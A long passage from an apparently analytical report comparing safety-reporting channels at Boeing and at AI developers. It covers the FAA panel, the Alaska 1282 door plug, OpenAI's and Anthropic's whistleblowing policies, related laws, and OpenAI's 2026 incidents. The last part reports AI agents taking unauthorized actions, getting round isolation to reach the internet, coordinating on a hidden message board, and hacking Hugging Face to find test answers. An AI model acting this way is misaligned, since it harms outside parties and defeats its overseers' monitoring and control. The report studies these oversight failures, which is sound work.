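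The panel's body of evidence is unusually large, but most of it is qualitative. The panel often wrote that "many" employees lacked particular knowledge without giving a percentage, and confidentiality agreements kept proprietary information out of the published report. Boeing handled the logistics of the interviews, and some interviewees said its lawyers had briefed them beforehand. If this affected their answers, it probably made them more guarded rather than more critical.

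Employees did not understand which of Boeing's reporting systems to use, or when. They doubted that Speak Up would keep them anonymous. Boeing did not consistently tell people what happened to their reports. Employees mostly preferred to raise concerns with their manager, but Boeing did not consistently enter those concerns into its safety records.

Because of a flaw in the design, managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could also investigate safety reports, including reports from their own part of the company. Some employees told the FAA panel that they hesitated to report for this reason.

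The panel judged that Boeing's reorganisation had left fewer opportunities to interfere with delegated employees, but managers could still retaliate through pay or furlough rankings. Some delegated employees reported that their managers' behaviour had changed after they raised concerns, or that they had received new assignments they hadn't asked for. In some places, engineers still reported to their supervisors from before the reorganisation and had little contact with their new ones. Company supervisors, who influenced engineers' pay and careers, also took part in the yearly audits of the engineers' work for the FAA.

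Some of the problems came from the FAA, where staff described cases in which managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the delegated employees and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either. An ombudsperson inside Boeing can do little about such agreements.

The panel did not assess the ombudsperson separately in any of its 27 findings. When it asked for figures showing whether protections for delegated employees were working, Boeing supplied none, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring those protections. Boeing did measure safety when setting executive pay, but the panel calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4% of the 2022 annual bonus.

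The panel made 53 recommendations. It wanted Boeing to make investigations independent enough for employees to trust them, tell people promptly what happened to their reports, and record concerns that staff raise informally with a manager. Boeing, the machinists' union and the FAA already ran a joint programme in Washington state that let workers report safety problems without punishment, similar to NASA's scheme for pilots. The panel recommended extending the Washington programme to every Boeing site.

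### The missing bolts

On some 737s, a panel called a door plug fills an opening that could otherwise hold an emergency exit. Four bolts stop it from sliding up and out of its frame. On 5 January 2024, about six minutes after Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 took off from Portland, Oregon, the left door plug tore away at nearly 15,000 feet. The pilots landed safely, and seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries.

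The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the bolts were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. According to its report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the problem began with five damaged rivets.

The fuselage arrived at Boeing's Renton factory from the supplier Spirit AeroSystems with the plug bolted in place. On 1 September 2023, Boeing staff noticed faulty rivets beside the plug. Spirit's workers had to replace the rivets, but only Boeing's workers could open the plug to give them access. A Spirit mechanic recorded on 6 September that the job was done, but Boeing's inspectors found that someone had only painted over the rivets. Meanwhile, the aircraft kept moving down the production line.

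By 17 September the dispute had reached the third tier of Boeing's management. That evening someone wrote in the factory's message log that if the plug had to come out, a removal record must be written first. This record lists the steps for putting the parts back and requires inspectors to check the result. The next morning, while the only door worker with experience of opening plugs was on leave, somebody opened the plug without a removal record.

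Somebody closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when none of the door team was on duty. A photograph that employees texted to one another that evening shows the three visible bolt positions empty. By the next day interior panels covered the plug, and an inspector signed off the job after checking that the paperwork was complete, without looking at the aircraft.

The NTSB never learned who opened or closed the door plug. Nobody who gave a statement or an interview admitted to knowing, and investigators noted that a climate of fear would discourage anyone who knew from saying so.

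A reporting line could have helped that evening only if someone had realised the bolts were missing, but the underlying problem was well known.

### Ten years of warnings about removed parts

Boeing substantially revised its instructions for removing parts 11 times between 2013 and 2023. One executive said that whenever people failed to follow the instructions, the company tried to clarify or add something, so the instructions became steadily more complex. By 2023 they ran to more than 50 pages and listed more cases in which workers didn't need a removal record than cases in which they did.

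From 2018 to 2023, 16 regulatory cases involved the instructions. Boeing disclosed nine of the cases and the FAA raised the other seven. Boeing's internal auditors also kept finding unauthorised removals on several production lines.

Employees also filed 35 reports about the removal instructions through Speak Up between January 2019 and April 2024. Some may have been reactions to the accident, since the period extends more than three months past it and the NTSB did not break the reports down by date. By April 2024 Boeing had closed 25 reports and was still investigating the other 10.

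Managers responded mostly with reminders. Between 2020 and 2023 they issued 12 quality alerts about removals, usually by email. These were much like the written notices that railway review teams favoured. In June 2023 Boeing opened a formal review of the risks in its removal process, and on 24 July it again reminded all employees about the paperwork. Eight weeks later, somebody opened the door plug without a removal record.

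The risk review was still unfinished when the plug blew out, and so was a review of training that Boeing had started partly because experienced workers had reported through Speak Up that new colleagues needed more training. Speak Up worked in this case, because the warning reached people with the power to act and they opened a relevant inquiry. But they were too slow, and their earlier remedies had relied on workers following instructions that Boeing's own executives considered unwieldy.

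Both reviews were part of Boeing's safety management system, a company-wide method for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and checking that remedies work. Boeing had promised the FAA such a system in a 2015 settlement. It began operating in June 2021 but had not fully reached the 737 production line by the time of the accident. The NTSB called it immature.

Investigators asked 15 inspectors, managers, production workers and contractors about the system, and none could explain what it was. Most were comfortable taking concerns to their manager, and few had used the formal channels. A few, including one manager who feared reprisals, worried that a report would reflect badly on them. Fifteen people interviewed after an accident can't represent the whole factory, so the NTSB prepared a much wider survey of safety culture for October 2024. A seven-week strike delayed the survey, and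 in December the NTSB abandoned it because the answers would no longer describe the factory as it was in September 2023.

The FAA had missed the pattern too. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors completed 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 suspected violations, none of which specifically mentioned the removal instructions. The agency also usually destroyed its files on violations five years after closing a case, which made it hard to notice recurring faults.

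### Which failure had recurred

The technical cause was new, since software that relies on one sensor has nothing in common with four missing bolts.

The door plug failure bears a fairly loose organisational resemblance to the MAX crashes. In both cases an employee had pointed to a weakness and Boeing had not fixed it. But the crashes followed a design decision about software that Boeing had not fully explained to the FAA, while the door plug failure involved inexperienced workers and a confusing procedure that Boeing and the FAA had discussed many times.

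The door plug failure is better compared with the factory's own history. Workers had repeatedly removed parts without the required record, and Boeing had responded with revisions and reminders. The failure was an organisational recurrence of a manufacturing problem that Boeing had known about for ten years, this time with much worse consequences. It resembles the Toledo fire, where BP had investigated an earlier overflow reported by its staff but had not fixed the right thing.

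Undocumented removals were probably not routine for door plugs in particular. Boeing's records contain 62 cases since 2018 in which staff opened or removed a plug and completed the paperwork, though unrecorded openings would not appear there. After the accident, airlines checked nearly all of the 171 similar aircraft covered by an FAA order and found the bolts in place.

The crashes may also have contributed indirectly to the door plug failure. Boeing cut production afterwards and stopped replacing people who left, and it lost many older workers because of the pandemic. From 2022 it hired quickly, and many recruits had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to 25–30% over a decade. Boeing did not formally assess the risk of this change. Experienced workers could complain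 about it through Speak Up, but a reporting channel could not replace the lost experience.

### More reports after the accident

In early 2024, Boeing said that employees had submitted over 500% more Speak Up reports in January and February than in the same months of 2023. The company saw the increase as progress towards a culture in which people report problems without fear of retaliation.

Critics thought that employees had more concerns to report and that some who spoke up still faced retaliation. In April 2024 Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, told a Senate subcommittee that managers had sidelined and threatened him after he raised concerns about how the company joined sections of its 787 aircraft. Boeing disputed his safety claims. Two months later Dave Calhoun, then the chief executive, told the same subcommittee that he knew retaliation happened at the company.

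A rise in reports cannot by itself settle which side is right. A third explanation may account for much of this increase, because almost the whole period came after a frightening and widely publicised accident, and Boeing had also begun asking for reports. It held meetings on safety and quality at every major commercial aircraft site, and more than 70,000 employees eventually took part. People may have reported more because they were asked to, and reporting could fall once the meetings stop.

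Whistleblower complaints about Boeing to the FAA also rose sharply in 2024. At Millstone, reports to the company doubled while allegations to the regulator hardly changed, a sign of growing trust in the internal channel. Boeing's figures don't show that shift, but trust may still have grown, because the FAA administrator was publicly encouraging people to come forward and this could have increased complaints to the agency. More useful evidence would be the share of reports that investigators confirm, how long repairs take, and how often employees report a problem Boeing had supposedly fixed.

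### Changes in the factory and at the FAA

Boeing has since updated Speak Up to make it easier to use. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) states that the agency agreed with all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations and was tracking each one. The recommendations include better protection of anonymity and faster feedback. Agreement does not ensure that they will be carried out, since the panel also found a reorganisation that existed only on paper.

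The most promising changes don't depend on anyone speaking up. A 737 may no longer move to the next position on the line until workers have finished certain critical jobs, unless managers assess the risk and plan how to control it. In September 2023 this rule might have held the aircraft in place while the two companies argued about rivets. The rule resembles the written limits that make stop-work authority more useful, but managers who are behind schedule could start treating the exception as routine.

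In 2024 Boeing also introduced documented on-the-job training for new door workers, who must watch each listed task, do it with help, and then do it under supervision ten times. Only employees with extra training can now open a removal record. Boeing and Spirit designed a backup device that holds the door plug in place even without the bolts. Workers can't fit the wall panels until they engage the device. In May 2025 Boeing expected to start installing it on new aircraft in 2026, once it was certified.

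The FAA halted the expansion of 737 MAX production after the accident, put more inspectors in the factories and began weekly meetings with Boeing. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the agency said it had "fundamentally changed" how it oversees the company. OPB (2025) reported that Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, thought Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, had made many safety improvements but that the company needed to do more.

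In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegated colleague to sign off a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the colleague had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. If the FAA is right, this is a much closer repeat of Boeing's earlier organisational failures than the door plug was, because delegated employees had described the same pressure in 2016. The alleged pressure came after Boeing had launched Speak Up, reorganised the approval unit and appointed an ombudsperson. One allegation isn't enough to tell whether such pressure had become rarer.

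Later that month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. It had taken that task away from the company in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. In October, the agency raised the limit on 737 production from 38 to 42 a month.

Boeing has until 2027 to meet the FAA's new requirement for a safety management system, 12 years after it first promised one. Before the accident, FAA inspectors had no guidance for checking Boeing's voluntary system, and most of those the NTSB interviewed had not been trained to check it. The FAA's fixes to its own oversight have target dates as late as March 2028. The NTSB has also asked the FAA to appoint an independent panel to review safety culture across Boeing's commercial aircraft business, including among the production workers the NTSB had been unable to survey.

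## How AI developers designed their internal channels, 2024 to mid-2026

OpenAI used to require departing employees to promise not to disparage it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. The rule became public in May 2024. OpenAI has since dropped it, and whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, according to The Information. The rule put pressure on former employees, who would otherwise have been unusually free to talk because they no longer had a job to lose.

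In June 2024 a group of people, mostly current and former OpenAI employees, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reported their claim that AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke out about safety. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to give employees an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted protection for people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that existing whistleblower laws were not enough because these mostly cover illegal conduct, and governments had not yet regulated many of the risks that worried them.

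In 2024, an engineer who reported a safety problem at an AI developer could usually cite only the company's own promises, not a federal rule as an engineer at a nuclear plant can. Much therefore depended on how the company handled reports that it had broken those promises.

### OpenAI's first published policy

OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). In October it published a three-page policy on raising concerns, the first from a company training the most capable AI models. OpenAI promised to investigate alleged misconduct, including violations of its AI safety policies, but it would send complaints about business decisions, such as research plans and product launches, to the team responsible for the subject (OpenAI, 2024).

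If an OpenAI employee complained that the company was launching a model too early, the complaint could go back to the people launching it. Boeing had a similar flaw, since managers could investigate safety reports from their own part of the company.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in 2024 that supports people inside AI companies, reviewed the policy with outside experts. It objected most to the role of OpenAI's lawyers, whose first duty is to protect the company. It also found no deadlines for responding to people who raised concerns, no sign that directors oversaw the system, and no clear statement of what would trigger an independent investigation. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sets out these objections and also assesses the replacement policy.

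### Reporting a skipped test at OpenAI

Suppose an engineer discovers that colleagues are about to release a model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, even though the company's own safety rules require the test. A reporting channel is well suited to this case because someone who understands the problem can already see it, unlike the gas in a well or the bolts behind a wall panel, and there may be days or weeks left before the release.

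Under the policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted on 12 January, the engineer would normally first raise the problem with colleagues or a manager. If that fails or feels unsafe, the engineer can go to the Compliance team, either directly or through the Integrity Line, which Compliance runs. Staff can use the line to question an anonymous reporter without learning who it is. OpenAI says it can't retrieve the technical data that would identify the person. In 2024 it had also forbidden employees to try to identify anonymous reporters, but the new policy's section on confidentiality doesn't repeat this.

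Compliance's next step depends on how it classifies the report. OpenAI counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, which it investigates. It lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for severe risks, as an "AI safety concern". For these concerns, Compliance consults relevant experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are, or pass the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a committee of directors. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

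The engineer probably doesn't know whether colleagues skipped the test deliberately, and an investigation is meant to find out. The classification could therefore decide that question before anyone has collected the evidence. Skipping a test might also count as misconduct if it broke the law, which has become more plausible since California began requiring large developers to follow their published safety frameworks.

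The deadlines also favour misconduct cases. OpenAI aims to acknowledge these within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to tell the person when the review has finished, which may be too late if the release is a week away.

OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct case, and an employee who distrusts Compliance can report misconduct to the legal department, human resources or a manager instead. The policy doesn't describe a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. It forbids retaliation, including against someone who refuses to take part in misconduct, so an engineer who declined to sign a false statement that the test had taken place should be protected. But colleagues could carry on with the release while Compliance investigates, because the policy doesn't require them to stop.

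### The same report at Anthropic

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, covering suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that Anthropic handled other misconduct under unpublished policies. Staff could report anonymously through software from NAVEX, the hotline company whose records Stubben and Welch studied.

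At Anthropic, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan. Reports about him went to the company's president. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, also lets employees report to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. If a report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director.

This alternative matters because the Responsible Scaling Officer also approves decisions to develop and release models. An engineer who complains to the officer that a model is being released untested will often be asking the officer to investigate a decision the officer has approved or is about to approve.

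Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct confirmed problems in proportion to their seriousness and document what it finds. Directors receive quarterly updates on all reports, confirmed or not, and are told promptly about any confirmed report involving a material safety risk. Anthropic may announce such cases publicly but doesn't have to. It also promises not to impose non-disparagement agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

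Skipping the test might not violate the policy at all. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on a fixed list of tests and began asking for a broader argument that a model was safe enough. That makes sense, because tests go out of date quickly and a model can be dangerous in ways the list doesn't cover. But it also makes a violation harder for an employee to show, because managers could argue, perhaps correctly, that other evidence made the missing test unnecessary.

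| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | A manager or Compliance | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive |
| Who looks into it | Compliance and relevant experts; a formal investigation only for misconduct | The company; no separate investigator named |
| If it concerns the recipient | A conflict check in misconduct cases | If it concerns the officer, a director must be among the recipients |
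| Anonymous reporting | Yes, with two-way contact | Yes |
| Promised timing | Deadlines for misconduct, none for safety concerns | "Promptly" |
| Does work have to stop? | No | No |

Anthropic describes two other routes for its employees, an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. It also has a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, so a skipped test could breach one document and not the other. Boeing's employees found it hard to tell which reporting system to use, and Anthropic's could have the same difficulty.

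### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI disclose

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on Google's public code of conduct and several internal policies. Elon Musk's company xAI keeps its policy private. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, that the policy applied only to its own employees. That is a weak reason for secrecy, because OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies with broadly the same scope, and job applicants might want to read xAI's.

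In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute published companies' answers to a survey. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all claimed that the staff who handle whistleblowing reports could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. xAI's policy explicitly covered only violations of law, so it might not cover a skipped test that broke no law. xAI also reported no deadlines and no specific technical measures to protect anonymous reporters. Google DeepMind claimed the strongest timetable, with an outcome within 90 days and a right to go to regulators if the company missed its deadlines. Outsiders can't check such claims when a company hasn't published its policy.

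Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was the only one of the five American developers that did not answer that survey. Meta took part in the next one. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but judged that Meta had undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Employees deciding whether to speak up will probably pay more attention to how Meta treats critics than to the wording of its policy.

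### How outsiders rate the policies

AIWI found that OpenAI's 2026 policy significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. Compliance had taken over the central role from the lawyers, safety concerns had their own category, and people who raised concerns could expect to hear back. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so they may not have caused the changes.

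OpenAI's system still has gaps that would matter to an engineer with a serious complaint. The company doesn't explain how independent Compliance is from executives, offers no appeal, and doesn't commit to measuring whether the system works. AIWI also warned that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable, because most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason.

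The Future of Life Institute (2025) scored whistleblowing policies in more detail in November 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI published their current ones. These are its averages, out of 10:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who may use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
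| Oversight and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The three leading companies scored well on access to their reporting channels but poorly on handling reports. None of the five companies earned any points for acknowledging reports within a week, allowing appeals or monitoring for retaliation after a case closed. OpenAI has since improved on acknowledging reports and, for some kinds of misconduct, on monitoring for retaliation. The differences between the top three are too small to mean much, and the ratings are based on written rules, which TVA's nuclear plants also had.

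The institute's wider index for July 2026 grades governance and accountability, which includes whistleblowing. Its panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and xAI an F. No grade in the index is based on how many hazards a channel fixed or whether the same failure happened again.

AIWI is also wary of sending people to these channels without legal advice. It cites SEC figures suggesting that people who reported internally first made up about 75% of those in successful whistleblower cases in 2021, but 95% of documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups. If they described the same one, people who went to their employer first would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as the rest. Also, an employer can hardly punish someone for a secret report to the government that it never learns about. The comparison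 gives employees a reason to be careful, but it doesn't measure the danger at any AI company.

### One published figure

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work or contribute to a later catastrophe. METR asked whether anyone had used the whistleblowing channel to raise concerns about the report or the documents behind it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of violations related to sabotage risks or its measures against them.

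This zero appears to be the only usage figure from any of these companies, and it covers one kind of risk. Like any count of reports, it is ambiguous, since employees may have had nothing to report, settled problems with colleagues, not trusted the channel, or not known it existed.

Anthropic has committed to monitoring how its reporting policy works, and its directors now receive regular counts. AIWI wants companies to publish the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, how often retaliation follows and whether the people who reported were satisfied. Counts of confirmed reports and repeat problems would measure recurrence better. The number of employees who went to a regulator instead would also be useful, since that comparison showed growing trust in the internal channel at Millstone.

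### Who can block a release

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results of dangerous-capability tests and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can overrule it. In this respect it resembles other safety advisory boards, although it works closer to daily decisions than the Baker Panel did at BP. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to overrule the group.

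OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors, has more authority. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The engineer who knows about the skipped test has no guaranteed way to reach the committee, because Compliance decides whether to pass the concern on. The committee might therefore not hear about a problem that would justify stopping a release, as happened to senior NASA officials before the Challenger launch.

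Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide together whether a model's risks are acceptable. They then send their decision to the directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust can elect directors and over time may appoint a majority of them, so it influences who runs Anthropic but usually has no vote on a particular model.

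One exception covers the argument that releasing a risky model adds little danger because competitors already sell similar ones. If this argument plays a major role in Anthropic's decision, the directors and the trust must both approve the risk report, so either could block the release. Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether the role is "major", and executives could avoid the vote by basing their case on something else.

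Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewer. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, but they receive the report at about the same time as the trust, after executives have approved it. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier. An outside firm will also check about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures, which might uncover a skipped test months after the release.

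Employees who can read the complete risk report provide another check, because they might notice that a test is missing. Until July 2026, Anthropic gave the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now guarantees the full text to at least 200 people and gives the others a lightly edited version. The change is understandable because the company is growing and some details are sensitive, but fewer people can now spot an omission in the parts Anthropic removes.

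The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against its executives' wishes. The institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a dangerous test result to a release decision.

Developers have also weakened their promises to stop. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. Anthropic's policy once committed it to keeping its models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay highly capable models mainly when it has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards too, though it may pause in other cases. It argues that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace. That could well be true, but the change leaves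 employees with fewer promises to hold the company to.

The US government ordered the clearest halt of a released model in this period. In June 2026, within days of the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security and acting under export-control rules. The Future of Life Institute's account doesn't mention an employee's warning as the reason.

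### No ombudsman and no right to halt a training run

None of the major developers has announced an independent ombudsman. When the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey asked who could receive reports, none of the four American companies that answered chose the option "Ombudsperson". The institute's scores also include an "Ombudsperson Channel", on which OpenAI and Meta received full marks, but there the term means a reporting line run by an outside contractor. A contractor can keep a caller's name secret but, unlike BP's ombudsman, doesn't advise the caller or press managers for an answer.

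These channels look weakest when the engineer is unsure whether a missing test breaks a rule, which rule it breaks or whether the report would reveal who sent it. An ombudsman outside management could discuss these questions in confidence before the engineer commits to anything. AIWI offers a similar service from outside, Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without disclosing confidential information. But neither an ombudsman nor an outside expert could hold up the release.

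Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives individual employees the right to halt a training run, in which computers build a model from data, often over weeks or months. Google, Meta and xAI have not announced such a right, though their private policies could include one. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's protection for people who refuse to take part in misconduct, which lets them withdraw only their own work.

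Pausing a training run is in one respect easier than shutting down a refinery unit, which can release flammable liquid if it goes wrong. Engineers regularly save copies of a model during training and can usually resume from the latest one, so a mistaken pause wastes expensive computing time but is rarely dangerous. However, danger is harder to see in a training run. Someone on an oil platform may smell gas, while a researcher sees graphs and test results that colleagues may interpret differently.

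For the skipped test, a written limit would be more useful than a personal right to stop work. The company could bar the release of a model until a named person outside the product team confirms that every required test is complete. Boeing has a similar rule that a 737 can't move along the production line until workers have finished certain jobs. The engineer would then only need to persuade others that a result was missing, not that the model was dangerous. Anthropic's objection to fixed lists still applies, so the company would need a way to replace outdated tests, and the team whose release is late shouldn't decide which ones to replace.

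### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called by its bill number, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel and protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the company or the authorities. Under AIWI's reading, the company must also:

- update the reporter every month during an investigation;
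- report to its officers and directors every quarter;
- remind employees of their rights every year; and
- handle complaints about senior leaders separately.

OpenAI's policy doesn't explicitly commit to any of these four, though the company may do them in practice. The engineer currently has no deadline from OpenAI for a safety concern, so monthly updates would be an improvement.

The law protects "covered employees", those responsible for dealing with critical safety risks. An engineer who runs biological tests would presumably qualify, but a salesperson who overhears that someone skipped a test might not. OpenAI opens its anonymous line to everyone, which AIWI takes as a sign that the company interprets the law generously.

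European protection reaches more people. Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections* dates the start of whistleblower protection for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act to August 2026. OpenAI's European appendix extends its policy to former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers where EU law requires it. According to the appendix, the law may also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the company and the authorities failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. In most other cases, a person who goes to the press without first going to the authorities takes a considerable legal risk.

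The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it by late January 2026. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, July 2026) offers recommendations for legislators and notes that existing state and federal protections vary greatly in how well they work.

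One of those gaps affects people who report concerns internally, as their employers ask. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects financial whistleblowers, does not shield someone from retaliation unless they have also reported to the SEC. An engineer who tells only Compliance about the skipped test can't rely on the Act.

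## How the AI developers' channels performed in the incidents of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI several times halted work on models that had acted without permission, changed its safeguards, restarted, and then saw similar behaviour. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little human supervision. OpenAI already had a hotline, a policy on raising concerns and a committee of directors that could delay a release, so these incidents are a useful test of whether such channels stop failures from recurring.

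### The first pause

According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model trained for long tasks took actions that staff had not allowed while they were trying it out. OpenAI paused access to the model after these failures, which its existing tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the failures, trained the model to take fewer unauthorized actions and began monitoring whole sequences of its actions. It also gave users more control over what the model did.

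The problem was discovered while people were using the model, but OpenAI doesn't say in its summary who noticed it, how they reported it or who ordered the pause. OpenAI published the summary on 20 July, the same day its investigators linked its agents to a break-in at another company.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Between 10 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into its systems to look for answers. OpenAI had meant to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they got round both restrictions. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the activity.

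OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face incident. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about the message board. On-call staff investigated and decided that the test didn't need to stop.
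- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, security staff opened an incident. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were online again and had a new board.

The leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen it in May. OpenAI doesn't say in its account whom those colleagues told, or whether they used a formal channel. Either way, the warning did not get from the people who noticed the hazard to the people who could deal with it, as happened with the Thiokol engineers' objection before the Challenger launch.

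The June alert failed at a different step, because it reached people who could have stopped the test but did not recognise the danger. The same problem occurred on Deepwater Horizon. The July repair was more like the Toledo refinery's response to its 2019 overflow. Staff fixed the fault they had found and restarted, and the agents found another way out within three days. This was a technical recurrence, because the same service again gave isolated agents a route to the internet.

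A new alert on 19 July finally led staff to halt the test. According to the log in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the alert came at 12:03 and the first shutdowns at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents gained high-level access to part of OpenAI's own systems.

The breach and the first pause shared an organisational cause, which was that OpenAI protected some uses of its models but not others. It was already monitoring many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. It had also removed safeguards that customers' versions carry, to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software in its customer version could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. BP had similarly appointed a monitor for its refineries but not its drilling rigs.

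The test added to the pressure because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. OpenAI now rewards models for stopping safely when a task seems broken or impossible.

### The August pause

After the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting that work resume.

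The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff used the time to strengthen the research systems, test them against attacks and extend monitoring. OpenAI kept the largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller ones. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra* (2026).

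It isn't clear how much of this was a response to Hugging Face. OpenAI had also found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that those rules already committed OpenAI to pausing at that level. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". If so, a limit set in advance had more effect than the warnings from May to July.

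The announcement doesn't name the person or committee that ordered the pause. OpenAI also judged for itself when it had enough evidence to restart, like NASA after Columbia and unlike the owner of Millstone.

The most useful change was a new rule for severe alerts. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. Under this rule, the on-call staff in June would have needed evidence that the alert was false to let the test continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

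The protection takes a lot of computing power, roughly a fifth of what the monitored work uses. It also depends partly on reading the notes a model writes as it reasons, and some OpenAI researchers worried that newer models revealed less in them.

The 30-minute rule applies to automated alerts. OpenAI is writing a procedure for assessing and passing on employees' reports of misbehaviour, and clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. But it hasn't promised that an employee's warning will stop work by default, so the team that saw the message board in May would still have to persuade someone to stop it.

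### The September incident and GPT-6.1 Astra

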